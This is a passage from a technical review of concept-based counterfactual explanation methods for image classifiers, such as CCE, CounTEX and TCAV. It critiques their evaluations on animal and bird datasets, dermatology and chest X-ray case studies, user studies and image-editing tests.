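Here p<sub>y</sub>(w) is the probability of the desired class, and D(w) is the mean squared difference between the CLIP embeddings before and after the change. The search runs for at most 100 steps and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. A user can add a concept by typing a word, so making a long list of concepts takes very little effort.

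When Kim and colleagues replaced words in the descriptions with near-synonyms, such as "containing" with "having", the rank correlation between explanations was close to 1. They contrast this with CCE's low correlation after resampling, but resampling is a harder test. New example images can change what the concept means, while replacing a preposition or verb leaves the concept word unchanged. A closer comparison would replace "grass" with "lawn", or retrain the projectors on different images.

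### What the projection loses

The projectors reproduce embeddings only approximately. Kim and colleagues measured the error relative to the size of the original embedding and compared it with the average difference between pictures of the same class. They tested ResNet18 and ResNet-50 (lower values are better):

| Mapping | Error, ResNet18 | Error, ResNet-50 | Same-class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
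| Classifier to CLIP | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| CLIP to classifier | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.71 and 0.77 |

The researchers consider this sufficient because all errors are well below the difference between two pictures of the same class. That standard is too lenient for explaining a single misclassification, because a model can easily give two pictures of one class different labels. For ResNet18, the error in recovering the embedding is almost half the same-class difference. If the measure uses squared distances, as its name "normalized mean squared error" suggests, an error of 0.33 means that the recovered embedding is off by about 57% of the original's length.

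Because of this loss, the head may give different probabilities even before the method adds any concept. With all scores at zero, it receives Q(P(b(x))) instead of b(x). CounTEX could then "correct" an error partly through the projection. A simple safeguard would be to check that the round trip alone preserves the original mistake and exclude images where it doesn't.

*LG-CAV* (2024) uses CLIP more directly. It measures how strongly CLIP associates a concept description with each picture in a common pool, then uses these values to train a concept vector in the classifier's own embedding space. The paper reports better vectors than earlier methods on four datasets and nine network architectures. Such vectors could in principle replace those in CCE's bank without changing the search or the validity constraints. They may not improve CCE's explanations, though, because those also depend on the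 penalties and limits.

### Comparison on animals and birds

Kim and colleagues compared CounTEX with CCE on two datasets that list the attributes of every class. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) describes 50 animals with 85 attributes, and CUB-200-2011 describes 200 kinds of bird with 312. If the network predicts "zebra" and the target is "polar bear", attributes that polar bears have and zebras lack should get high scores, and attributes that zebras have and polar bears lack should get low ones. The evaluation ignores attributes that both animals have or both lack.

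The researchers summarise the agreement with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attribute of the target class scores higher than a randomly chosen attribute of the predicted class. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

| Classifier | Dataset | CCE | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear layer | Animals | 0.64 | 0.81 |
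| CLIP with a linear layer | Birds | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | Animals | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | Birds | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Animals | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX does better in all six cases, by 0.05 to 0.17. Its advantage on the CLIP-based classifiers cannot come from the projectors, because these classifiers already work in CLIP's space and don't need them.

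Several other differences could have contributed. CCE needs example pictures for every attribute, and Kim and colleagues collected them through Google image search. A search for a concept such as "back color: green" may return few birds that are green only on their backs. The comparison therefore tests CCE with concept vectors built from quickly collected pictures. That may be realistic for a user without annotated pictures, the situation CounTEX addresses, but it doesn't show how CCE would perform with carefully chosen pictures.

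The AUROC also favours explanations that give many concepts a nonzero score. Suppose five attributes belong only to the target class and five only to the predicted class. An explanation that scores one target attribute positive, one attribute of the predicted class negative, and the other eight zero makes no mistakes. Its AUROC is still only 0.68, because 16 of the 25 pairs are ties and each tie counts as half. If all ten attributes had scores with the correct sign, the AUROC would be 1. CCE is designed to produce short lists, while CounTEX stops before its penalties have removed many concepts. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the length of the explanations rather than their accuracy.

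### Attributes people use and features a network uses

Even a perfect AUROC would not prove that an explanation describes the network. The attribute lists record how people distinguish the classes, and they stay the same whichever network is being explained. For the network that recognises dogs by snow, an accurate explanation would put snow first, but snow is not an attribute of dogs. An explanation that listed fur and a muzzle would match the attributes much better but miss the fault.

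In one of CounTEX's own examples, the picture shows a polar bear and the target is "grizzly bear". The explanation includes the concepts brown and white, but also campsite and iceberg. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on typical backgrounds. They may be right, but the attribute evaluation could not test this because it limits the concept list to the attributes in the dataset.

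Another difficulty is that CLIP has learned from captions that zebras are striped and polar bears are white. A method based on CLIP might therefore rank the attributes sensibly even where the classifier uses other features, particularly if the inverse projector carries these associations back into the classifier's space. Running CounTEX on a network with random final weights would help to measure this effect. If the explanations depend on what the classifier has learned, CounTEX's AUROC should fall to about 0.5.

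The 20 networks with planted correlations would provide an even better comparison, because the training data determine the expected answer. Kim and colleagues checked one explanation by editing a photograph of a hippopotamus, but the AUROC comparison does not test the network's behaviour in this way. It supports only the narrower claim that CounTEX's rankings agree better than CCE's with the way people describe animals and birds.

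### A later test of CounTEX

CounTEX looks weaker on a different task. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) examines classifiers that label photographs as private or public. Its method, DeX, uses a vision-language model to describe the photograph and a language model to extract tags from the description. It then subtracts the text direction for up to three tags at a time from the image's embedding and checks whether the classifier's answer changes from "private" to "public". Among the successful changes, it selects those that best combine high confidence with similarity to the original embedding, and shows three that differ from one another.

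The researchers had to program CounTEX themselves because its code was not public. They used two collections of photographs, PrivacyAlert and VISPR:

| Measure | Collection | CounTEX | DeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a changed answer | PrivacyAlert | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures with a changed answer | VISPR | 100% | 92% |
| Named concepts found in the picture | PrivacyAlert | 35% | 75–77% |
| Named concepts found in the picture | VISPR | 15% | 75–77% |

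CounTEX always changed the answer, but often by altering more than 50 concepts. The last two rows use an automatic image tagger to check whether the concepts are in the picture. For CounTEX, these rows cover only the three concepts with the largest negative scores, the ones it removes. Most of its main explanations involved removing something that the tagger could not find.

The comparison favours DeX because DeX chooses its concepts from a description of the same picture. The new version of CounTEX also started from random scores, and stopping early may have left some of that randomness in the results. Still, the test exposes a real weakness in CounTEX, which has no validity constraints to stop it from removing a concept that is already absent. The comparison did not include CCE, whose constraints would help only to the extent that its concept classifiers are accurate.

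Baia and Cavallaro also found that CounTEX gave identical or very similar explanations for many pictures, which they think may be due to its fixed list of concepts. Their classifier's two classes and linear head may also contribute, because they give each concept direction the same effect for every picture. Without limits that depend on the picture, the search then changes the scores in nearly the same proportions each time.

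Automatically discovered directions can also change a prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues took a picture that ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence, removed one concept from some of its patch embeddings and added another. Removing a concept did not change the class in either of two trials, but adding one changed it to "runway" with 57% confidence in one trial and to "apartment building" with 22% in the other.

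However, changing the predicted class is weak evidence for an explanation, because meaningless directions can do it too. Baia and Cavallaro tried 200 random noise vectors on each picture. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, at least one vector changed the predicted class for 22% of the PrivacyAlert pictures and 46% of the VISPR pictures. At a threshold of 0.7, the shares fell to 3% and 26%.

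## Clinical case studies and studies of users

Unlike the researchers in the planted-correlation experiments, a hospital that downloads a classifier doesn't know its faults in advance. Abid and colleagues therefore also applied CCE to two medical classifiers with unplanned errors and discussed the explanations with a dermatologist and a cardiologist.

### Skin photographs

The first classifier assigns each photograph to one of 114 skin conditions. The researchers trained it on 80% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images, most of which have a label for skin colour. Its accuracy is 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

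The researchers supplemented the 168 general concepts with eight suited to skin photographs: dark skin, skin hair, zoom, brightness, contrast and three kinds of blur. They learned the "dark skin" concept by comparing pictures of the darkest skin types with pictures of the lightest.

The main finding concerns allergic contact dermatitis, a rash that appears after contact with an allergen. The training data contain 259 pictures of it on light skin, 137 on intermediate skin and 24 on dark skin. Dark skin thus appears in 6% of these pictures, compared with 14% of all pictures in the collection with a skin-colour label. A network could learn from this that dark skin counts against the diagnosis. The CCE results are consistent with this explanation, as dark skin was among the three concepts with the most negative scores in 23 of 24 misclassified dark-skin pictures of the condition.

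However, the counts are not quite consistent. A random 80/20 split with 24 training pictures would leave about six test pictures, not 24 or more. Either the split was very uneven for this group or one of the numbers is for a different set of pictures.

For three other pictures, CCE's explanations concerned image quality: less blur for one, more zoom for another and less skin hair for the third. For this classifier, CCE also sometimes returned the concepts "water" and "ashcan".

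Abid and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM++, a saliency method, on two of the dark-skin pictures. The highlighted regions did not indicate skin colour. A heat map can hardly single out skin colour, because it covers the same area as the rash. Concepts have an advantage here because they can name a property that has no location of its own.

### How to read "remove dark skin"

If CCE proposes less blur, someone can take a sharper photograph, but a patient's skin colour cannot be changed and is not a defect of the picture. The score for "remove dark skin" means only that moving the embedding away from the dark-skin vector raises the probability the head gives to allergic contact dermatitis. Together with the 24 training pictures, it suggests a gap in the data, and the sensible response is to collect more pictures of the condition on dark skin. Lightening the photographs might also raise the probability,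 but it could hide signs of the disease.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their method generates images of how a patient's chest X-ray would look if the patient were a different age or sex. They stress that such a change addresses a question about appearance and does not represent a clinical action.

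The explanation based on training data can also be tested, because the collection has 114 conditions and the share of dark-skin pictures presumably differs between them. If scarcity causes the negative scores, they should be strongest for conditions where dark-skin pictures are rarest and disappear where such pictures are common. Abid and colleagues report the comparison for only one condition.

### Chest X-rays

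The second classifier detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It is a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer neural network, trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its mean AUC, the probability that it scores an X-ray showing pneumothorax higher than one that doesn't, is 0.903 on NIH X-rays but 0.779 on X-rays from Stanford.

All NIH pictures show the chest from the front or back, while the Stanford collection also includes lateral (side) views. Abid and colleagues randomly selected 150 lateral pictures that the network had misclassified. "Lateral view" had the most negative score in all 150. The cardiologist expected a network trained without lateral views to perform poorly on them.

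The fall in AUC reflects the whole change of hospital, so it does not measure that problem alone. The two hospitals may also differ in their equipment, patients and labels.

### The missing comparison group

The result of 150 out of 150 would be weak evidence if CCE also gave "lateral view" the most negative score in lateral pictures that the network classified correctly. Abid and colleagues do not report running CCE on such pictures, or on correctly classified dark-skin pictures. The scores might therefore indicate that a concept is present rather than that it caused the error.

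The method's rules make this a serious possibility. Under the default limits, a concept that CCE detects in a picture can only have a negative score or zero. If the detector for lateral views is good, that concept will therefore not get a positive score in practically any lateral picture, whether or not the picture was classified correctly. The bank may also have contained only the six concepts named for this experiment: lateral view, anterior-posterior view (a frontal view), enlarged heart, partly collapsed lung, gender and age under 24. In that case, at most four other concepts could have received the most negative score, because a lateral picture should not contain the frontal view.

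A negative score requires that removing the concept helps the correct class. But if the network has two classes and a linear head, as in the experiments with animals, moving away from "lateral view" shifts the log-odds of pneumothorax in the same direction for every image. All 150 errors must then have been of one type, either missed cases or false alarms, and the 150 explanations repeat a single fact about the final layer.

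The same fact would also affect explanations of correct predictions. Suppose the network missed pneumothorax in all 150 pictures, and removing one unit of "lateral view" raises the log-odds of pneumothorax by 4. If the correction doesn't come from another concept instead, the score for "lateral view" is negative whenever the probability of pneumothorax is below 0.97, because the benefit and penalty balance as they did for the invented zebra. A lateral picture correctly classified as pneumothorax with a probability of 0.80 would therefore get the same type of explanation as a misclassified one.

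The skin classifier has a non-linear head, so the effect of removing dark skin can vary between pictures, which makes its result of 23 out of 24 less automatic. But this network makes so many errors that it may misclassify a dark-skin picture for reasons unrelated to skin color. If it misclassified light-skin pictures of the same rash just as often, dark skin would be a poor explanation for the errors, even if its scores were strongly negative.

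One useful check would be to run CCE on correctly classified pictures with the same diagnosis and the same view or skin type, and compare how often the concept comes up and how large its score is with the results for the misclassified ones. Both collections record the relevant property, so the researchers could also have compared the network's accuracy on lateral and frontal pictures, and on dark and light skin, without CCE. A large difference would confirm a problem with the group, but not the cause of each error.

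Xing and colleagues make comparisons within each patient by generating the patient's X-ray in another view. This keeps many differences between patients out of the comparison, provided that the generator changes nothing else important. They report that the generated images can reveal and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

### What a doctor's judgement can confirm

The dermatologist found the explanations plausible as reasons why the pictures might have been hard to classify. This kind of review helps to rule out nonsensical explanations, and it suggests that the concepts make sense to the people who would use them. But a dermatologist knows what makes diagnosis difficult for people and can't tell from that which features this network uses. For example, blur would be a plausible explanation for an error on any blurred picture, even one that the network would also have misclassified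 in perfect focus.

In a stricter test, doctors would rate CCE's explanations mixed with lists of other concepts visible in the same pictures, without knowing which were which. If the two kinds of list got similar ratings, plausibility would not be evidence for CCE. Even a clear preference for CCE would show only that its lists match doctors' expectations better.

Researchers also disagree about what an implausible explanation means. Abid and colleagues expect users to discard suggestions such as "ashcan". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead uses a language model to label concepts as relevant or irrelevant, and treats a classifier's reliance on irrelevant concepts as a sign of spurious reasoning. A suggestion like "ashcan" could result from a fault in either the concept bank or the network, so users who discard every odd suggestion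 will also discard evidence of shortcuts that nobody expected.

### Do concepts help people to reject a faulty model?

Abid and colleagues left user studies to future work, so the closest evidence comes from related methods. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before.

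Some of the classifiers were sound, while others relied on an artificial signal, such as a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. To verify this, the researchers added the signal to clean pictures of other classes. They counted a model as faulty only if its prediction changed to the class linked to that signal in more than 85% of cases. The 20 networks with planted correlations did not have to pass this check.

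One group of participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals, and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

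Only participants who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people need to know what to look for. However, users of TCAV and of saliency maps gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one with or without a warning. The warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both models by one point, so it may have made them more suspicious of both instead of better at telling them apart.

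The rating is also an imperfect measure. In pilot tests for a different study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV without human judges, on networks that estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. When the signal a network relied on was among the tested concepts, TCAV detected reliance on a hospital tag or stripes but did poorly on background blur. When the signal was not among them, the scores for anatomical concepts such as the wrist did not differ significantly between sound and faulty networks. This does not show that the scores were the same, but it gives little reason to expect that scores for other concepts will point to a missing one. CCE's much broader concept bank is more likely to include the signal or something close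 to it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. A classifier given only the explanations distinguished sound models from faulty ones better than chance for every type of explanation tested, even on pictures without the spurious signal. Concept extraction did worst and was useful only for pictures that contained the signal. The explanations may therefore contain information that a person cannot see, which is little help to a developer reading a list of concepts.

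### A simple picture grid as the competitor

Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations work better than showing users only pictures and predictions. They created two kinds of abstract animal, built from blocks, that differed in the position of their legs. In the training data, body colour and block shape also correlated with the class, while background and posture did not. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network.

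The preregistered main study recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree, and analysed the answers of 192. Each saw one of three displays:

- a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the network assigned them to either class;
- counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changes as the network's answer moves from one class to the other;
- automatically discovered concepts without names, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures.

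| Attribute | Relevant? | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Body colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All answers | | 81% | 84% | 32% |

Participants who saw concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many could not work out what a highlighted region meant, because the highlighting often covered the whole animal and could have referred to its colour, shape or rotation. CCE avoids this problem by naming each concept, so the 32% result is weak evidence of how well people would understand its lists. However, a wrong name, such as "inside arm", could mislead people.

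The results for counterfactual pictures are more relevant to CCE. The pictures helped participants find the colour bias, but overall they were not significantly better than the grid. The background also changed very slightly along with the relevant attributes, and 12 of the 21 participants who mentioned this change wrongly concluded that the background mattered. A CCE can contain similar side effects, such as a small score for a concept whose vector overlaps with that of the important concept, and readers may take them just as seriously.

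The grid's success sets a higher standard for CCE, which Abid and colleagues present as an improvement on looking through errors by hand. Anyone who viewed a page of the 150 misclassified X-rays would notice that they all show the chest from the side. CCE would be more valuable for faults that are hard to see, and a fair user study would focus on those.

### Newer studies

Several later studies are more favourable to concepts, but they measure different things. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) tested concept explanations on 120 online participants, who judged why a car had behaved as it did. The researchers measured whether participants moved away from a mistaken account. They deliberately didn't measure agreement with the correct account, because the explanation practically stated it. The results therefore can't show whether participants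 understood the car or only gave up their first idea. A convincing but false explanation might also have led them to give it up.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) identifies a broader gap in earlier research. Experiments had shown that deliberately wrong explanations make people less accurate when they work with an AI system, but had not established whether correct explanations help people understand the model. Image tasks make this harder to determine because participants can fall back on their own intuition. Someone who reads "snow" in an explanation of a dog picture can guess a plausible reason for the model's output, even if the explanation is wrong. *When more precision is worse* (2026), which examines how people judge a model's internal representations, also suggests that concept explanations may not enable people to draw valid conclusions.

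*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes the most encouraging result, from an earlier experiment in which people repaired a biased model by removing concepts from it. Their choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as fine-tuning or an automatic search for the best concepts to remove. People can evidently make good use of a list of concepts when the model predicts from those concepts. But CCE explains ordinary networks, from which a developer cannot simply delete a concept such as "snow".

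Such experiments may also make the fault easier to find than it would be in practice. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warned participants about spurious correlations, gave the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, and asked them to mark irrelevant concepts. The researchers had also added possibly spurious concepts to one model's concept bank. Like the warned group in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, these participants had a warning that a developer with an unexplained error would not have.

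## Tests that change the image itself

CCE adds a concept by shifting the embedding and running only the head, so the layers that turn pixels into features never process the concept. For a misclassified dog on a lawn, CCE might recommend adding snow. A stricter test is to replace the lawn with snow in the photograph and run the new picture x′ through the whole network. If the head is linear, the edit changes the logit of class k by

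a<sub>k</sub> · (b(x′) − b(x)),

whereas CCE's shift changes it by

w · d<sub>max</sub> · (a<sub>k</sub> · c).

The second value predicts the first only if real snow changes the embedding in roughly the same way as the snow vector, at least in the directions the head uses. Testing an edited image can therefore reveal errors that a calculation on the embedding misses. One such error appeared in the earlier two-dimensional example, where CCE could recommend removing a concept that had no influence on the output.

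Editing the image also avoids relying on the concept bank, with its wrong labels and arbitrary units. But it is hard to produce an image that differs only in the concept. If adding snow also hides the dog's legs, the model's output reflects both changes.

### The causal concept effect

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) define precisely what such a test measures. In their model, concepts such as cars, bicycles and lighting combine with random variation to produce an image's pixels, and the classifier computes its output from the pixels alone.

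The definition uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference. The expression do(C = 1) means that someone intervenes in the process and makes concept C present, leaving all other concepts as they are. The expression C = 1 without the operator only selects pictures that already contain the concept. The causal concept effect is the difference in the classifier's average output between the two interventions:

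CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here I is the picture and E is the average over all pictures the process can produce.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with street pictures in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. As an invented example, suppose half of the pictures show a car, and bicycles appear in 90% of the pictures with cars and 10% of those without. The network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 if there is a bicycle and 0.1 if there is none, whether or not there is a car. Its average output is then 0.82 for pictures with cars and 0.18 for pictures without, a difference of 0.64. But adding or removing a car never changes the output, so the causal concept effect is zero.

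The definition assumes that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which fails if two concepts exclude each other. The effect also depends on how the pictures are made. Pasting the same cut-out car into every scene may give a different result from photographing streets with real cars.

### The coloured bars

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on artificial pictures that each contained one red or green bar. The network had to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. In the biased training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green.

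The researchers recoloured each test bar without changing its position or width, and the network gave the same answer for both colours. With enough training data, it had learned to ignore colour despite the strong correlation between colour and class, so the true effect of colour was zero. The TCAV score for colour was nevertheless 1.0, the highest possible. When the two colours were equally common in each class of the training set, the TCAV score and the true effect were both zero.

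When the correlation was somewhat stronger, so that 98% of horizontal bars and 2% of vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour rose to 0.47. How often a feature appears with a class in the training data therefore does not show whether the network uses it.

### Estimating the effect with generated pictures

For ordinary photographs, nobody controls the process that made the picture. Goyal and colleagues therefore approximate it with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. The encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and the decoder turns a code, a class label and a concept label back into a picture. They use it in two ways:

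- The decoder-only estimate draws a random code and decodes it twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent. The classifier processes both pictures, and the difference in its outputs is averaged over many codes.
- The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a given picture, encodes it and decodes it with the concept label reversed. It then compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the generated picture.

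The encoder-decoder estimate is closer to CCE's purpose, because it can focus on a single picture or on a set of misclassified ones.

To check both estimates on photographs, the researchers pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these classes because the two are easy to confuse, and with more distinct classes the classifiers learned to ignore the object. Because they controlled the pasting, they knew the true effect. The second column of the table gives the share of pictures in each class that contain the concept (red for the bars, the pasted object for the scenes). The "no intervention" column compares the average outputs for existing pictures with and without the concept.

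| Pictures | Share in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | No intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
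| Scenes | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The decoder-only estimate stays within 0.06 of the true effect in these rows. The encoder-decoder estimate is often far too low, possibly because it compares a real picture with a generated one, so imperfections in the generated picture affect the difference. The decoder-only estimate compares two generated pictures, which probably share most of their imperfections.

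TCAV does not estimate the same quantity, because its score ignores the size of an effect. There was therefore little reason to expect 0.58 instead of 1.00. The more serious failure is in the first row, where a concept with no effect scores 0.76.

On handwritten digits in which colour correlated with the digit, both estimates were at most 0.005 above the true effect, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094 depending on the strength of the correlation. The comparison without an intervention overestimated the effect by about 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish men from women in photographs of celebrities, with blonde hair as the concept. The true effect is unknown in this case. The encoder-decoder estimate agreed closely with the result from StarGAN, another generative model, but both could be wrong in the same way.

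Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder can learn the same correlations it should help to separate, for example by drawing cars whenever it adds bicycles. They propose two checks. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. For the digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second adds a meaningless random label, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. These checks can reveal a bad generator, but passing both does not prove that the estimate for another concept is right.

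### Does CCE have the same weakness as TCAV?

Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV, not CCE. The score of 1.0 for a colour that the network did not use has two possible explanations, which have different implications for CCE.

One problem with TCAV is that it counts only the signs of the slopes. If every picture had a slope of 0.001 towards green, the score would be 1.0 even though colour hardly mattered. CCE largely avoids this problem because its penalties reduce the scores of such weak concepts to zero.

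The other is that the colour vector may partly represent orientation. A network that ignores colour may discard most of the colour information before its last layers. In the extreme case, the embedding contains none. If the example pictures for "green" and "red" also come from the biased collection, the concept classifier can separate them only by orientation. It would still be right for 90% of the pictures, well above CCE's accuracy threshold of 0.7. The "green" vector would point towards vertical bars, and CCE would recommend adding green to a vertical bar that the network took for a horizontal one, even though repainting the bar would not change the network's prediction.

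CCE reduces this risk by learning concepts from a separate collection of pictures, so biases in the classifier's training data do not automatically enter the concept vectors. But the separate collection has its own correlations. For example, its correlation between grass and green led CCE to attribute the misclassification of a green apple to grass.

Goyal and colleagues also argue that confounding does not arise as such for most explanations of single images, because an image's pixels fully determine the output. There is no average over images in which the effects of cars and bicycles could mix. The same argument applies to part of CCE, since the embedding and the shift fully determine the head's new output, whatever the training data looked like.

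However, they make an exception for methods that change pixels using a model learned from data, which they leave to future work. CCE changes embeddings instead of pixels, but the reason for the exception still applies because CCE learns its directions from example pictures. We can be certain how the head responds to a shift, but the name given to that shift depends on what the example pictures had in common.

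### Apples without colour

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on pictures they had altered. They used SqueezeNet, a small network trained on ImageNet, where the photographs of Granny Smith apples are always in colour. They took a correctly classified photograph of an apple and blended it step by step with its greyscale version. The probability of "Granny Smith" fell until the network misclassified the apple, in one case as a mortar. They ran CCE at each step, and the score for greenness rose as the colour disappeared.

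When they repeated the experiment with 25 photographs, the average greenness score rose in the same way, although a few pictures did not follow the trend. In a similar test, they removed the red from pictures of a robin and a strawberry until the network misclassified them. Redness then became the most important concept for correcting the error.

The advantage of this design over the planted correlations is that it establishes the cause of each error separately. The network recognised the apple before the colour faded but not afterwards, and nothing else in the photograph had changed. On average, CCE correctly identified the missing property.

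A rising score is weaker evidence than it seems, though. For the invented zebra, with stripes as the only concept in the explanation, the optimal stripes score is

(3.57 − s) / 4,

where s is the log-odds of "zebra" before the change. If s falls from 3 to −1, the score rises from 0.14 to 1.14. It would rise just as much if someone had blurred or darkened the picture without touching the stripes, as long as the score stayed within its limits. Greenness may similarly rise whenever "Granny Smith" becomes less likely for any reason, simply because adding green favours that class.

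The validity constraint also affects the greenness score, allowing it to be positive only once the concept classifier no longer detects green in the photograph. A score that becomes positive at that point confirms that the concept classifier recognises green, but not that the missing green caused the error.

A control would be to blur the same 25 apple images until the network misclassifies them. If CCE attributed those errors to blur and gave greenness a low score, that would show it can distinguish between causes. The redness result is partial evidence of this, since redness not only increased but ranked above all other concepts.

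### The hippopotamus in the field

The apple experiment damages a picture and then generates an explanation. Kim and colleagues instead started with an explanation from CounTEX, their text-based method, and then edited the picture. A classifier built on CLIP and trained on the 50 animals of AwA2 had misclassified a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros. CounTEX identified water as the concept to add most and field as the concept to remove most. The researchers used a text-guided editing program to change the background to water while preserving the animal, and the classifier then labeled the image a hippopotamus.

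Running the new picture through the whole network provides a kind of confirmation that CCE's explanations usually lack. For this photograph, the edit was enough to correct the answer, but it both added water and removed the field, so it does not show which change mattered. Testing a hippopotamus on a plain grey background would help to separate the two. If the classifier recognised it there, the field had caused the error and the water was unnecessary.

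Another useful test would be to run the photograph through the editing program without changing the field. Such programs redraw parts of the picture, and a slightly altered outline or skin texture might be enough to change an uncertain prediction.

One success is also very little evidence of how often the method works. Even if the example wasn't hand-picked, one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. To estimate the rate, the researchers would have to edit a random sample of misclassified images as CounTEX recommends. They would also need a comparison group with edits that CounTEX did not recommend, because water might help the classifier recognize hippopotamuses regardless of the explanation. The experiment tested CounTEX, not CCE, but researchers could test CCE's recommendations the same way.

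### Rendering concept vectors in chest X-rays

Editing photographs by hand is slow, so several researchers use a generative model to make the change. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, do this with the same kind of concept vector that CCE uses. They use an autoencoder trained only to compress and reconstruct chest X-rays. For each finding, such as an enlarged heart, they learn a concept vector from the compressed codes of 250 X-rays with the finding and 250 without it. They then add the vector to an X-ray's code or subtract it, and decode the result into a new image, where the enlarged-heart vector makes the heart look larger or smaller.

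The difference between the original and the altered X-ray should be greatest where the finding is. To measure this, the researchers compared the changed area with boxes that mark the finding. They used intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match has a value of 1. They compared their method with Latent Shift, which moves the code in the direction that most affects a classifier. The values for concept vectors below come from averaged vectors learned on NIH X-rays.

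| Finding | Concept vectors | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Partly collapsed lung | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The method works for the enlarged heart but fails for the other findings. For smaller findings, adding the vector often produced no meaningful change in the image. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reconstructs small details too poorly, and that one direction cannot represent a finding that appears in different parts of the lung, whereas the heart is always in roughly the same place. CCE might have similar trouble with small objects that can appear anywhere in a photograph.

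Averaging several vectors made the results much more consistent across batches of X-rays. For partly collapsed lungs, single vectors from different batches of NIH X-rays had an average cosine similarity of 0.27, while averaged vectors reached 0.97. But averaged vectors from NIH and Stanford X-rays had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, so the vector for the same concept depended heavily on the hospital.

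The researchers did not run the altered X-rays through a classifier to see whether its prediction changed, so their results don't show whether a diagnostic network relies on the alteration. The results do show whether a concept vector can produce a visible change in the right place, which is a precondition for testing an explanation.

### Faces and combinations that rarely occur

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, use a more powerful generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. Their version, C-VCE, contains a layer that predicts named attributes, such as smiling, from the noisy picture. To edit a face, the method proceeds as follows:

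1. It adds noise to a compressed version of the photograph, which erases some of the detail.
2. At each step of removing the noise, it replaces the predicted attributes with the ones the user wants, for example changing "smiling" from 0 to 1.
3. It calculates which regions affect the attribute most, allows changes there, and ties the rest of the picture to the original.

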